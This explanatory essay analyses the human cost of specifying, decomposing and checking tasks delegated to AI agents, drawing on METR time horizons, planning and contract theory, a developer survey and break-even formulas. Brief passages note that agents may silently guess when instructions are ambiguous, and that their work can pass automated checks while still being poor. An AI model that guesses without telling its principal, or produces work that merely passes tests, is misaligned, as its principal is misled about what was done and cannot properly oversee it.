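# Specification cost: the human work of breaking goals into tasks for AI agents

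## What it takes to hand a goal to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, with little or no help between steps. The person or organisation it works for is its principal. Lawyers and economists use "principal" in much the same way, for anyone who engages somebody else to act for them. The basic difficulty is older than AI. The principal knows what they want, but the agent doing the work has to learn it.

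People usually hand a goal to an AI agent in writing. A specification states what the agent is to do, within what limits, and what counts as done. The specification cost is the time and skill that the principal, the person handing over the goal, needs to work this out and write it down. A goal too large for one task also needs decomposition, in which somebody breaks it into subtasks, settles their order and works out how their results fit together.

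Suppose a small clinic wants fewer missed appointments but has not decided what anybody should do about it. It could give an agent a bounded task with stated limits and a stated end, which is scoped delegation. Or it could give the agent the goal itself and let it decide which tasks serve that goal, which is an open-ended mandate. Under scoped delegation, the clinic does the decomposition, meaning it breaks the goal into tasks. People often argue that decomposition is the hardest and most valuable part of the job. If so, an agent that accepts only bounded tasks leaves that part to the clinic.

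### The steps of a delegation

A person who delegates a goal to an AI agent goes through eight steps: having the goal, putting it into words, splitting it into parts, handing over the parts, answering the agent's questions, approving a plan, checking the results and combining them. Real projects return to earlier steps, and small ones skip some. The agent does the task between the approval and the check.

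Only the principal can decide what the goal is, and this is harder than it sounds. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that in real workplaces it is sometimes unclear what task needs doing, and that goals may change as people work on a project. A principal who hands off the work has to settle the goal earlier, knowing less, and may miss reasons to change it that they would have found by doing the work themselves.

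The principal also has to put the goal into words, though an agent can help with the drafting. Whatever the principal cares about but does not write down is lost, and an instruction with such a gap is underspecified. Some gaps are oversights that a second reading would catch. Others come from tacit knowledge, the things a person can do or recognise but cannot fully state, and rereading does little to fill those.

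The principal splits the goal into tasks under scoped delegation, and the agent does so under an open-ended mandate. Often they share the work, with one proposing a split and the other correcting it. How much is lost in the splitting depends on the work. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of AI agent measurements from the Berkeley non-profit METR, contrasts a thousand one-hour maths problems with debugging a complex system. The maths problems divide cleanly among a thousand workers. The debugging does not, because each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to somebody who knows the earlier attempts. If it is split into separate tasks, each worker lacks what the others learned. A split can also omit something the goal needed, in which case the goal fails even though every task succeeds.

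The principal hands over each part along with the files, access and background it requires. Background is the most likely to be left out. METR compares an agent doing METR tasks to a new hire or freelance contractor with little or no prior context, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with the project. An established employee already has that context, but for an agent the principal must find it and write it down, or do without it.

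An agent may ask for clarification before it starts a task or partway through. This takes work from both sides, because the agent has to notice that something is missing and the principal has to know the answer. If the agent doesn't notice, it will guess, and the principal may never learn that there was a choice to make. Too many questions are also a burden, since the principal delegated the task to save themselves work.

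Under plan approval, the agent proposes a way to break the goal into tasks, and the principal accepts, edits or rejects it before work starts. Reviewing a plan takes less typing than writing one, but it is harder to say whether it takes less thought, because the principal has to draw on their own knowledge to notice any tasks the agent left out.

Someone then has to check whether the result is right, and the checking cost is the time and skill the principal spends on this. In METR's tests, software does the checking, because the designers give each task a clear success criterion that a program can evaluate. Elsewhere, as Lee observes, people might not agree on the quality of finished work. The danger at this step is that work can pass its test and still be no good. This danger is real, since METR found that agents' performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic rather than algorithmic.

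Whoever split the goal into tasks usually combines the results, since that person or agent knows how the parts should fit. Parts that passed their own checks can still conflict with one another. The principal can compare the whole with the goal only after the parts are combined, so a mistake in how the goal was worded or split may not be discovered until all the work in between is done.

### How much an agent can do on its own

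Agents can now do far more between the hand-over and the check than they could two or three years ago, and this has changed which steps take up the principal's time. The usual measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed with a given reliability, most often 50%. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, and for most tasks uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the human time t. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits the logistic curve p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b ln t))) to the results, where p is the agent's chance of success and METR estimates a and b separately for each model. The 50% horizon is the t at which ln t = a/b. Asking for 80% reliability lowers ln t to (a − ln 4)/b, so the 80% horizon is always shorter.

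Lee lists 50% horizons of 4 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, and noted that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the chart as showing a horizon of about 4 hours for that model at 80% reliability.

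METR has since looked for harder tasks. When it introduced its current suite in January, it acknowledged that relatively few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models (METR, 2026). In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update for METR, presented evidence on the capabilities that matter for automating AI research and described them as increasingly hard to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the tasks METR added as far longer and more open-ended than the old ones. It gives a doubling time of four months for horizons on the original plot.

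A 12-hour horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The longest horizons are also uncertain, with a confidence interval for Opus 4.6 that runs from about 5 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she does not take the 12 hours literally, because the suite has few very long tasks and the human times for those are more often guessed than measured. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to account for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

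Each doubling also doesn't represent the same amount of progress. METR assumes that difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, relaxed that assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty hardly changes between 2 and 30 minutes and rises almost linearly elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold jumps.

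The more serious limit for delegation is that METR starts timing only once the specification exists, since the human testers generally get the same instructions as the agents. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes a METR task to write a program that processes payments and catches duplicates arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. Human experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to write it. The specification is 3,000 words long, and experts had proposed, vetted and edited the tasks in the collection over several laborious rounds. The time horizon excludes all of this preparation. Marcus is mainly disputing what the graph means, but his example also shows how much careful writing can go into a task that an agent then completes alone.

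METR acknowledges that its benchmark tasks differ from real ones, in part because automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduce the need for value judgements. Witkin quotes this acknowledgement in *Against the METR graph* and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since the same tests distinguish a model that manages 4-minute tasks from one that manages tasks several hours long. The tests do measure competence, but only at tasks that somebody else has already defined.

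Agents seem to do less well on the messier tasks found inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports estimated success rates on research tasks at the company. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Going by METR's chart, agents should by now succeed on two-to-four-hour tasks more than half the time. Success also varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs, but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

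Naam's estimates suggest a much wider gap. At 80% reliability, he puts the length of real tasks that agents can handle at about 9 minutes in Google's data and 16 minutes in OpenAI's. Some of the difference comes from how task length is measured. A specialist who knows the project may finish in a fraction of the time that METR's low-context testers need, and Naam cites an estimate that the specialist could be up to ten times faster. He argues that the remaining gap is still very large. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for errors in the agents' tools and for researchers who had given the agents ambiguous or unsolvable tasks, so even a sceptic about agents' abilities attributes some of their failures to how people set the work.

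Even on the less flattering figures, agents are taking on work that people used to do, so specifying takes up a larger share of the human time that remains. Suppose a job takes an hour to specify and seven hours to carry out. A person who does both spends an eighth of the time on specifying. If an agent carries out the job and the person needs an hour to check it, specifying takes up half of the person's time. As agents manage longer jobs, people spend less time on execution but still have to write the specification and check the result. People are also delegating more work. The median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents reached $2,400 a day at list prices in October, up 62% in a month.

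### Instructions and AI alignment

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Much of its research aims at systems that follow instructions, which someone must write. An agent can follow a specification to the letter and still damage its principal's interests if the principal left out something that mattered. Training the agent to obey more reliably does not solve this problem and might make it worse, since a less literal agent could have stopped to ask. Some people who worry about control would choose to specify narrow tasks even if they could avoid it, because such tasks create regular points at which a human can check what the agent has done.

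Whether they could avoid it depends on how well agents choose tasks for themselves. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America notes that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. METR's update included a similar test, in which models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff considered none of them useful. Yet newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on the same kind of task, against "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The designs are probably becoming competent without yet being worth using. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish, so a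 principal who hands over an open-ended goal has little basis for predicting how well the agent will choose tasks.

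## The argument that breaking a goal into tasks is the hardest part

A principal who cannot rely on an agent to choose tasks well has to choose them instead. Critics of narrow delegation think this leaves the principal with the wrong part of the job. Their reasoning has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Useful work usually starts from a loose goal, one that does not yet tell anybody what to do.
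2. The choice of decomposition settles most of what the result is worth.
3. Choosing a good decomposition takes expertise.
4. Under scoped delegation, the human makes that choice.
5. So scoped delegation leaves the hardest and most valuable part of the work with the human.

In scoped delegation, by definition, the human chooses how to split the goal into tasks. The argument's other premises are empirical. How often work starts from a loose goal, how much depends on the split and how much skill the splitting takes all differ from one trade to another.

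The premises also don't support a conclusion this strong. A choice can be valuable without being hard, such as deciding to see a doctor about a lump. The premise is only that breaking a goal into tasks takes some skill, but to be the hardest part, it would have to take more skill than carrying out the tasks.

### Three plans for one clinic

The clinic that wants fewer missed appointments could break its goal down in at least three ways. It could send reminders, which means pulling phone numbers and appointment times from the booking system, writing a message, sending it the day before and recording the replies. It could overbook, which means using past records to estimate how likely each patient is to miss an appointment, then booking a second patient into the slots where an absence looks likely. Or it could ring a sample of the patients who missed visits, ask them why, and then change its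 opening hours or arrange transport.

Once the clinic has picked a plan, handing it over is easy because each task has clear inputs and an obvious end. The only complication is that the plan to ask patients must be handed over in two parts, since nobody can specify the changes until they have answered.

The plans would affect the clinic and its patients very differently. Reminders are cheap and help people who forget, but they don't help a patient whose bus no longer runs or reach one whose number is out of date. Overbooking keeps the doctor busy when patients miss appointments, but it doesn't reduce the number missed. When both patients turn up, one has to wait, and if the people most likely to miss a visit are those with poor transport or insecure work, they will do most of the waiting. Asking patients is slower, and evening hours mean paying staff to work evenings, but only this plan could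 help someone who wants to come and can't. It might also show that most people simply forgot, in which case the clinic would end up sending reminders anyway, only later.

Carrying out a plan well would not make up for choosing the wrong one, since even a perfect overbooking system would leave just as many patients untreated. Choosing a plan also shows that the clinic had not decided whether it minds the doctor's idle time or the patients' missed care, and an agent given only the overbooking task would have little reason to ask. Still, the choice doesn't obviously take rare expertise, and a receptionist who talks to patients all day might choose better than a management consultant.

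### Earlier versions of the argument

Parts of this argument are about fifty years old, and the people who first made them did not all believe the rest of it.

Rittel and Webber (1973), in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning*, gave the fullest account of why the choice of tasks can determine the outcome. They distinguished "tame" problems, such as solving an equation or reaching checkmate in five moves, from "wicked" ones, which include nearly all public policy problems. Someone can write down all the information needed to solve a tame problem before work begins, but not a wicked one, because which information is relevant depends on the solution one has in mind. They wrote that "the formulation of a wicked problem is the problem!" For example, anyone who traces poverty to low skills has already turned towards schools as the solution, while anyone who traces it to ill health has turned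 towards health services.

The clinic's problem has the same form. If patients forget, the remedy is reminders, and if they can't get there, it is transport, so a clinic that picks an explanation has largely picked its tasks. Rittel and Webber add that evidence seldom settles the choice. If a city hires more police and crime still rises, defenders of the plan can reply that crime would have risen faster without the extra officers. People therefore tend to pick the explanation that suits their intentions and the actions open to them. They also tend to see problems at a level below the one they work at, so a police chief asked to name the force's problems will probably ask for better hardware. Solving a problem at too low a level can even do harm, as when computerising an office procedure makes it cheaper to run but harder to reform.

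Rittel and Webber's remarks on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things efficiently, closely resemble the argument about agents. Before anybody can optimise, somebody has to decide which solutions to allow and how to score them. Rittel and Webber thought this step was very likely more essential than the search for the best-scoring solution.

They give much less support to the premise about expertise. In their view, a wicked problem has no true answer, only answers that people who want different things judge better or worse, and leaving the choice to professionals would not necessarily improve the outcome. By this reasoning, the clinic's patients have as good a claim to choose as its manager. The choice belongs to people because their interests are at stake, whether or not they find it hard.

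Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, made the more general claim that people hardly ever encounter well-structured problems in the world, and that problems become well structured only while somebody is preparing them for a solver. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, had worked with Allen Newell on a program called the General Problem Solver. Before the program could start, somebody had to give it what amounted to a specification: a test for the finished state, a vocabulary for describing the states along the way, a set of moves, a list of the ways states could differ, and a table matching each difference to moves that might reduce it.

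He agreed that much of the effort in problem solving goes into structuring problems, but he rejected the idea that the real work ends there. He and Newell had pointed out that if it did, a person facing a series of similar tasks would find only the first one a problem, because they would already know how to approach the rest.

Simon's main example was the design of a house. The client gives the architect a family size and a budget. The architect breaks the house into a floor plan and a structure, and the structure into support, roofing and so on, until each piece is a problem with clear requirements. Some ways of dividing the house disrupt the connections between its parts less than others. The order also matters, since starting with the façade leads to a different house than starting with the rooms. This fits the premises about value and expertise. But the architect does the splitting, and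 Simon remarks that the more distinguished the architect, the less the client should have to supply the constraints. A client who hires a good architect therefore delegates the hard part. An agent that takes only bounded tasks is more like a builder, so someone else still has to break the goal into tasks.

Simon also quotes Sir Oswyn Murray's account of how a navy designed a battleship. The First Sea Lord set out the speed, guns and armour he wanted, and some fourteen departments worked on the details. Murray thought the most difficult stage came near the end, when the departments could see the whole design and found that their requirements overlapped. His account counts against the argument because combining the parts was harder than choosing them, although a better split might have left fewer conflicts to settle.

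Software provides a clear example of two ways to divide a task that both work but differ in quality. *On the Criteria to Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1971; journal version 1972) compares two designs for a small program that lists every line of a text under each of its words, in alphabetical order. One design follows the order of processing, with one module (a self-contained part of the program) to read the lines, another to rotate each line so that every word comes first in turn, another to sort the results and another to print them. The other builds each module around a design decision that the other modules don't depend on, such as how the computer stores the lines.

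Both programs produce the same list, so an automatic test of the finished list would pass both. But if the programmers later change how the computer stores the lines, they must alter every module of the first program and only one module of the second. With the second design, separate people can also start work sooner, because they have less to agree on beforehand. Parnas expected most programmers to propose the first design, so his example supports the premise about expertise as well as the one about value. He only reasoned about likely changes to one small program, and did not compare real projects.

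### Deciding, executing and delivering

The 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, applies the argument to AI. They expect AI to be transformative but to spread slowly, as electricity did. As it spreads, they think people will spend more of their working time controlling AI systems and specifying tasks. They point out that anyone who has outsourced software development knows how much effort it takes to state exactly what one wants. In a set of slides, Narayanan predicts that most future tasks will be about "specification & AI control".

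Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, describe many kinds of knowledge work as a sandwich of deciding, executing and delivering. AI compresses the middle layer, but they argue that better capabilities alone will not compress the other two. *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a conference keynote by Narayanan, places customers' requirements, specification and planning in the deciding layer, and coding and debugging in the middle. He estimates that the middle layer was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. He compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator, who controls the machine but leaves the lifting to it.

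Even if the one-third estimate is right, it doesn't show that deciding is the largest part of the job. The remaining two-thirds also includes delivery, which involves testing, maintenance and understanding the code well enough to take responsibility for it. Deciding could take less time than coding did, and the time a part takes is a poor guide to how hard it is.

Accounts from people who work this way suggest that the human's work shifts towards deciding what to do. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that spent five months building a product without writing any of its code by hand. The team estimates that this took a tenth of the usual time. Lopopolo sums up the arrangement as "Humans steer. Agents execute." OpenAI makes the agent the team used, and the team had no second project for comparison. In *The Bottleneck Moved*, a product manager describes writing an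 unusually exact specification for a small interface change, which an engineer then completed in under two hours. About 68 other feature requests were waiting. The manager now thinks the hard part is deciding which of them deserve such a specification, and in what order, and reports that no coding agent helps with this. This is one person's experience, but it illustrates the difference between choosing a request and writing a good specification for it.

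### What developers keep for themselves

Software developers have handed more of their work to agents than most people have, so they offer the best evidence of which parts humans keep. In *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026) began with what four well-known developers had written or recorded about their use of agents in 2025, and labelled each paragraph by who did what. In these accounts, the developers always broke the work into reviewable pieces themselves.

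The researchers then ran a survey in August and September 2026 that asked who should do each of 19 activities, on a five-point scale from the human alone to the agent alone. They discarded responses that left too many of these items blank, gave the same answer to all of them or failed an attention check, which left 242 of 413. They classed 171 of the remaining respondents as agent users because they used AI tools for software development, worked with coding agents at least monthly and named at least one agentic coding tool. The table gives the agent users' answers for some of the activities.

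| Activity | Human, mainly or alone | Both about equally | Agent, mainly or alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding what a task must achieve to be acceptable | 83% | 9% | 8% |
| Deciding when and why to refactor or clean up code | 74% | 17% | 9% |
| Defining what counts as evidence that a change works | 73% | 16% | 11% |
| Writing and improving prompts and task descriptions | 64% | 20% | 16% |
| Judging which information matters for a task | 46% | 26% | 28% |
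| Splitting work into chunks a person can review | 27% | 30% | 43% |
| Implementing, and checking with automatic tests | 15% | 19% | 66% |
| Building throwaway prototypes of different approaches | 4% | 12% | 84% |

Splitting work into chunks has therefore moved a long way from the human in about a year, which Ververs and colleagues attribute to agents' better planning. Among the 69 respondents who were not agent users, 55% would still leave it to the human. The shift does not refute the argument that people cannot give away decomposition, because a reviewable chunk is part of a change that somebody has already decided to make. Dividing that change into chunks is like dividing the reminder plan into steps, a much smaller matter than choosing reminders over transport. No survey item exactly matches the larger choice, but large majorities kept the two nearest ones for people: deciding what a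 task must achieve and deciding when to clean up code.

The survey is weaker evidence about difficulty. Respondents said who should do each activity, not who does it or which activities were hardest. They overwhelmingly agreed that developers must answer for an agent's mistakes, so they may want to keep a decision because they would be blamed for it, even if the agent could make it well. The researchers recruited respondents through personal networks and LinkedIn groups, and 63% of those who named a country worked in Germany. Respondents in Germany and elsewhere answered much alike, but the researchers do not claim that the sample represents developers in general.

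### Where each premise holds

The premise about loose goals fits new products, research, management and public policy, and it fits the start of a project better than the middle. Much decomposition is routine. An accountant who closes the books each month, or a builder who puts up a standard garage, follows a breakdown of tasks that somebody worked out long ago. Simon made the same exception for an architect who uses a standard design. Once the clinic has chosen reminders, it doesn't have to revisit that choice every morning. None of the writers above measured how much work starts from a loose goal, so the size of the burden on principals is a guess.

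The way a goal is split into tasks doesn't always determine most of the value of the result. Agglomerations' *The Last Ten Per Cent* describes the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which production depends on several essential activities and a weak link lowers the value of the whole. In the simplest version, value is proportional to q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, where each q is the quality of one activity. Poor execution therefore reduces value as much as an equally poor split does. The model also makes scoped delegation look fairly attractive, because a worker with fixed hours who passes one activity to a machine has more attention for the others. For example, a manager who no longer sends reminders by hand has time to check whether reminders are the right approach.

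The premise is also weaker when execution takes little time or money, because people can try several splits and keep the one that works. The developers in the 2025 accounts had agents prototype several approaches and then picked the most promising. Recognising the better of two finished things is usually easier than predicting it. Trying several splits doesn't help when the differences take years to appear, as with Parnas's modules, or when a trial has lasting effects. Rittel and Webber's example is a freeway, which nobody can build just to see how it works. The clinic is somewhere in between, since it can drop reminders after a month but may not win back patients who waited two hours because of overbooking. So the choice of split matters most in long-lived systems and in decisions that are hard to undo.

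In many jobs, execution is the scarce skill. A patient and a doctor may agree on a hip replacement in one appointment, but they need a surgeon to perform it. Fermat's Last Theorem takes a line to state, and mathematicians needed more than three centuries to prove it. Much of that effort went into finding the right intermediate results, which is a sort of decomposition, but the people solving the problem did it, not whoever posed it. The premise about expertise holds best for design work like Parnas's, where a poor split looks fine at first and people learn to avoid it only through experience.

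Even if choosing tasks is the hardest part, it may not be well paid. The economist Autor (2024) argues that expertise commands a high wage only if it is scarce and the goal it serves has market value. He contrasts crossing guards, whose median earnings are $31,450 a year, with air traffic controllers, whose median is $129,750, though both keep travellers from colliding. If agents make execution plentiful while people who can judge what to do remain rare, those people should earn more. But if most receptionists could pick the right plan for the clinic, doing so would pay very little, even though the choice would matter a great deal to patients. The forum post *Don't write off human labor yet* suggests looking for a wage premium on work that involves specification, which should appear as AI spreads if specification is a uniquely human contribution.

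Under scoped delegation, the human by definition chooses how to split the goal, but people can delegate in other ways, and some agents now propose a split for the human to approve. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises a related worry about Narayanan's view. People moved to brain work when machines took over muscle work, but it is unclear what they would move to if machines took over brain work. Deciding what to do is also brain work, so its difficulty alone is a poor reason to expect people to keep doing it. Accountability is probably a better reason, since developers who use agents overwhelmingly agree that people must answer for the agents' mistakes.

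## When writing the task down costs more than doing it

The time a person spends deciding what to do and writing it down reduces the time an agent saves, and on some tasks it cancels the saving entirely. *Management as AI superpower*, a January 2026 post on One Useful Thing by the business school professor Ethan Mollick, offers a rule for recognising those tasks. Mollick compares how long a task would take a person with how long that person needs to ask an AI for it, wait, and evaluate the result. He also considers the chance that any one attempt is good enough, since a low chance means asking and evaluating several times.

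Mollick's example is GDPval, a set of tests in which OpenAI had experts in fields from finance to medicine compare AI work with work by other experts. The experts who did the tasks took seven hours per task on average, and checking an AI's answer took about an hour. GPT-5.2 tied with or beat the human 72% of the time. Mollick calculates that someone who tried the AI first on every task, and did the task themselves whenever the answer was bad, would save about three hours per task.

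### The break-even point

Let H be the hours the principal would need to do the task alone, S the specification cost, C the checking cost and p the chance that the agent succeeds. A principal who delegates once, and does the task by hand if the agent fails, spends on average

S + C + (1 − p)H

hours. This leaves out the agent's working time, when the principal can do something else. Delegation saves time only if the total is below H, which means that S + C must be less than pH.

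In Mollick's example, pH is about five hours and C is one hour. A saving of three hours therefore leaves about an hour for writing the prompt and waiting, which is an assumed figure. If writing the prompt took four hours, there would be no saving.

Suppose a task takes eight hours by hand, an agent has a 50% chance of completing it, and checking the result takes an hour. Redoing the task after a failure adds four hours on average. If the specification takes one hour, the average total is 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 hours, and delegation saves two. If it takes 3.5 hours, the average total is 8.5, and the principal would do better to skip the agent. They would spend 4.5 hours if the agent succeeded and 12.5 if it failed. Delegation breaks even when the specification takes three hours.

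The shorter the task, the more often the agent must succeed for delegation to save time. If a one-hour task needs ten minutes of instructions and half an hour of checking, the agent must succeed more than two-thirds of the time. The same forty minutes of work on a ten-hour task would save time at a success rate of 7%, though few ten-hour tasks are so quick to check.

A better specification should also raise p. An extra hour of writing saves time overall if it raises p by more than 1/H, which is 12.5 percentage points on an eight-hour task. Spending 3.5 hours on that task's specification instead of one would therefore have to raise p from 50% to above 81%. On a forty-hour task the threshold is only 2.5 points per hour, so long tasks justify much more careful instructions.

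In one respect, the formula overstates the time delegation takes. It treats S as wasted whenever the agent fails, but some of that time goes on thinking the principal would have had to do anyway. One reader made a similar point in reply to Mollick, writing that explaining an idea often leads them to rethink it. If u hours of S are of this kind, doing the task after a failure takes only H − u hours. If two of the 3.5 hours went on deciding what the result should be, the average total drops from 8.5 hours to 7.5, which makes delegating faster on average than doing the task oneself.

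The formula also makes delegation look better than it is, because it assumes that checking catches every failure. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who catches only some of the AI's errors, with each extra bit of effort catching fewer. If the principal in the one-hour example catches 80% of failures, the average time falls from 6 hours to 5.2 because they don't redo the bad work they miss, but one result in ten is wrong without their knowing. In the paper's model, much of the loss can fall on the worker's employer, so delegating may benefit the worker while harming the employer. The worker's best choice is also almost always to delegate everything or nothing, so a slight difference in skill at checking can switch someone from one to the other.

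Some tasks are much harder to check than others. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists several task characteristics, including how hard the outcome is to validate, whether the effects are reversible, and how much success depends on preference.

### Trying again and using the specification again

Taking over after one failure is often a mistake. Suppose the principal revises the instruction, at a cost of r hours, and keeps going until the agent succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with chance p, there will be 1/p attempts on average, of which (1 − p)/p are failures. The average total is

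S + C/p + r(1 − p)/p.

With r at half an hour, the eight-hour task now takes 3.5 hours with the short specification and 6 with the long one, so even the long one saves time. After a failure, trying again is better than taking over as long as (r + C)/p is below H. In the example, (r + C)/p is 3 hours. If p were 10%, it would be 15 hours, and the principal should do the task themselves.

This assumes that one failure reveals nothing about the next attempt. An agent that always succeeds on half of all tasks and always fails on the rest also has a 50% success rate, but retrying after a failure is pointless. Mollick notes that people cannot reliably tell what an AI will do well on complex tasks, so the person delegating will seldom know whether a retry could succeed. A sensible policy is to retry when the instructions clearly caused the failure and to stop otherwise.

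Reuse makes a bigger difference. If one specification serves n runs, the specification time per run is S/n. The task with the 3.5-hour specification, which lost time on a single run, takes an average of 6.75 hours per run over two runs and 5.35 over ten, against 8 by hand. The clinic's reminder plan is also reused, since somebody writes it once and it runs every day. Reuse does not reduce C, so if checking each result takes longer than pH, no number of runs will make delegation save time.

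### The ceiling on the speed-up

Better agents raise p and may lower C, but some of the work stays with the principal however good the agent is. Let d be the share of H spent deciding what to do. If the principal keeps that part, an agent that did everything else instantly and perfectly would still leave dH hours of work, so the job would get done at most 1/d times as fast. If d is 0.6, the limit is about 1.67, and an hour of checking on an eight-hour job lowers it to 1.38. The 1/d limit is the same formula as Amdahl's law in computing, which limits how much a program gains from extra processors. Narayanan's estimate that execution was perhaps a third of knowledge work would imply a limit of 1.5 if people kept all the rest.

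But d can change. Mollick had a class of mostly executive MBA students, few of whom had ever coded, build startups in four days with AI tools. He estimates that they got an order of magnitude further than earlier students did in a semester. If that amounts to a tenfold speed-up, either deciding took up less than a tenth of the work or the tools sped up deciding too. The second is more likely, since the students also used chatbots for ideas and market research, and quick prototypes made it easy to change direction. Mollick based the estimate on his experience of past classes and had no control group.

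Agents can also help write the specification. Another of Mollick's readers recommends having the agent interview the principal and draft the document. The principal still has to read the draft, which takes time and effort. Rasmusen (2001), in *Explaining Incomplete Contracts as the Result of Contract-Reading Costs*, argues that the effort of reading contracts matters as much as the effort of writing them.

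### One hand-over or several

A principal can split a large goal into k subtasks or hand it over whole. Splitting takes S + C hours to specify and check each subtask, plus J hours to join the results. If the subtasks are equal in size and the agent succeeds on each with probability q, the expected total is k(S + C) + J + (1 − q)H hours. Handing over the whole goal takes an expected S₀ + C₀ + (1 − p₀)H hours, where p₀ is the probability that the agent succeeds on the whole. Splitting saves time if the extra hours of specifying, checking and joining come to less than (q − p₀)H.

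METR's curve gives a rough idea of how q rises as the parts shrink. If its parameter b is 1, the curve simplifies to p = T/(T + t), where t is the task's length and T is the agent's 50% horizon. The table applies this to a forty-hour goal and allows one hour of the principal's time to specify, check and join each part. The 12-hour horizon is METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, and the 48-hour horizon is hypothetical.

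| Number of parts | Principal's average hours, 12-hour horizon | Principal's average hours, 48-hour horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8 | 19.2 |
| 2 | 27.0 | 13.8 |
| 5 | 21.0 | 10.7 |
| 8 | 19.8 | 11.8 |
| 20 | 25.7 | 21.6 |

With the 12-hour agent, the best split has eight parts of five hours each. With an agent whose horizon is four times as long, it has five parts of eight hours, so the parts grow much more slowly than the horizon. The calculation favors handing over the whole goal by allowing only one hour to specify and check a week's work, but splitting is still better unless the horizon exceeds about 740 hours. This result is sensitive to how much of the principal's time each part takes. If each takes five hours, as it might when every worker needs the same long background, handing over the whole goal is better once the horizon passes about 91 hours.

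The comparison leaves out the risk of choosing the wrong tasks. METR's tasks come with specifications, so p₀ for an open-ended mandate should be lower than the curve suggests, because the agent also has to choose the right tasks. A principal who splits the goal can also choose the wrong ones.

The average time depends only on the average chance of success, so uncertainty about p₀ does not in itself count against the open-ended mandate. The uncertainty matters when a failure does more harm than wasting time. An agent with a wide mandate usually needs wider permissions, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) models the risk of an incident, which the principal bears, as growing with the square of the agent's authority. On that model's scale from 0 to 4, the top level has sixteen times the risk of level 1. The square is an assumption, but some added risk of this kind counts against the open-ended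 mandate.

### Contracts that cost money to write

Economists have studied much the same trade-off in contracts between people. *Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) explains gaps in contracts by the cost of describing the circumstances and what each party must do. *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2000) uses airport security as its running example. The principal wants the guard to search a passenger's bag if and only if it is red. A clause saying this describes an action and a circumstance, and costs 2c. "Search the bag" describes only an action, and costs c. Leaving the matter out costs nothing, but the guard will then do the wrong thing because the guard's interests conflict with the principal's.

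Suppose the two sides sign a one-off contract before anyone has seen the bag. Let v be the value of getting this matter right and f the chance that the bag is red. The full clause is worth v − 2c, the crude one is worth fv − c, and silence is worth nothing. If c is 1 and 80% of bags are red, silence is best when v is below 1.25, the crude clause when v is between 1.25 and 5, and the full clause when v is above 5. Battigalli and Maggi call the gap left by silence "discretion" and the gap left by the crude clause "rigidity". In their wider models, too, contracts leave low-value matters open, cover middling ones with blunt rules and spell out only the valuable ones.

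This carries over well to AI agents. A principal short of time should spend it on the few points where a mistake would be serious, use blunt rules such as "never contact patients directly" for the next most important points, and leave the rest to the agent.

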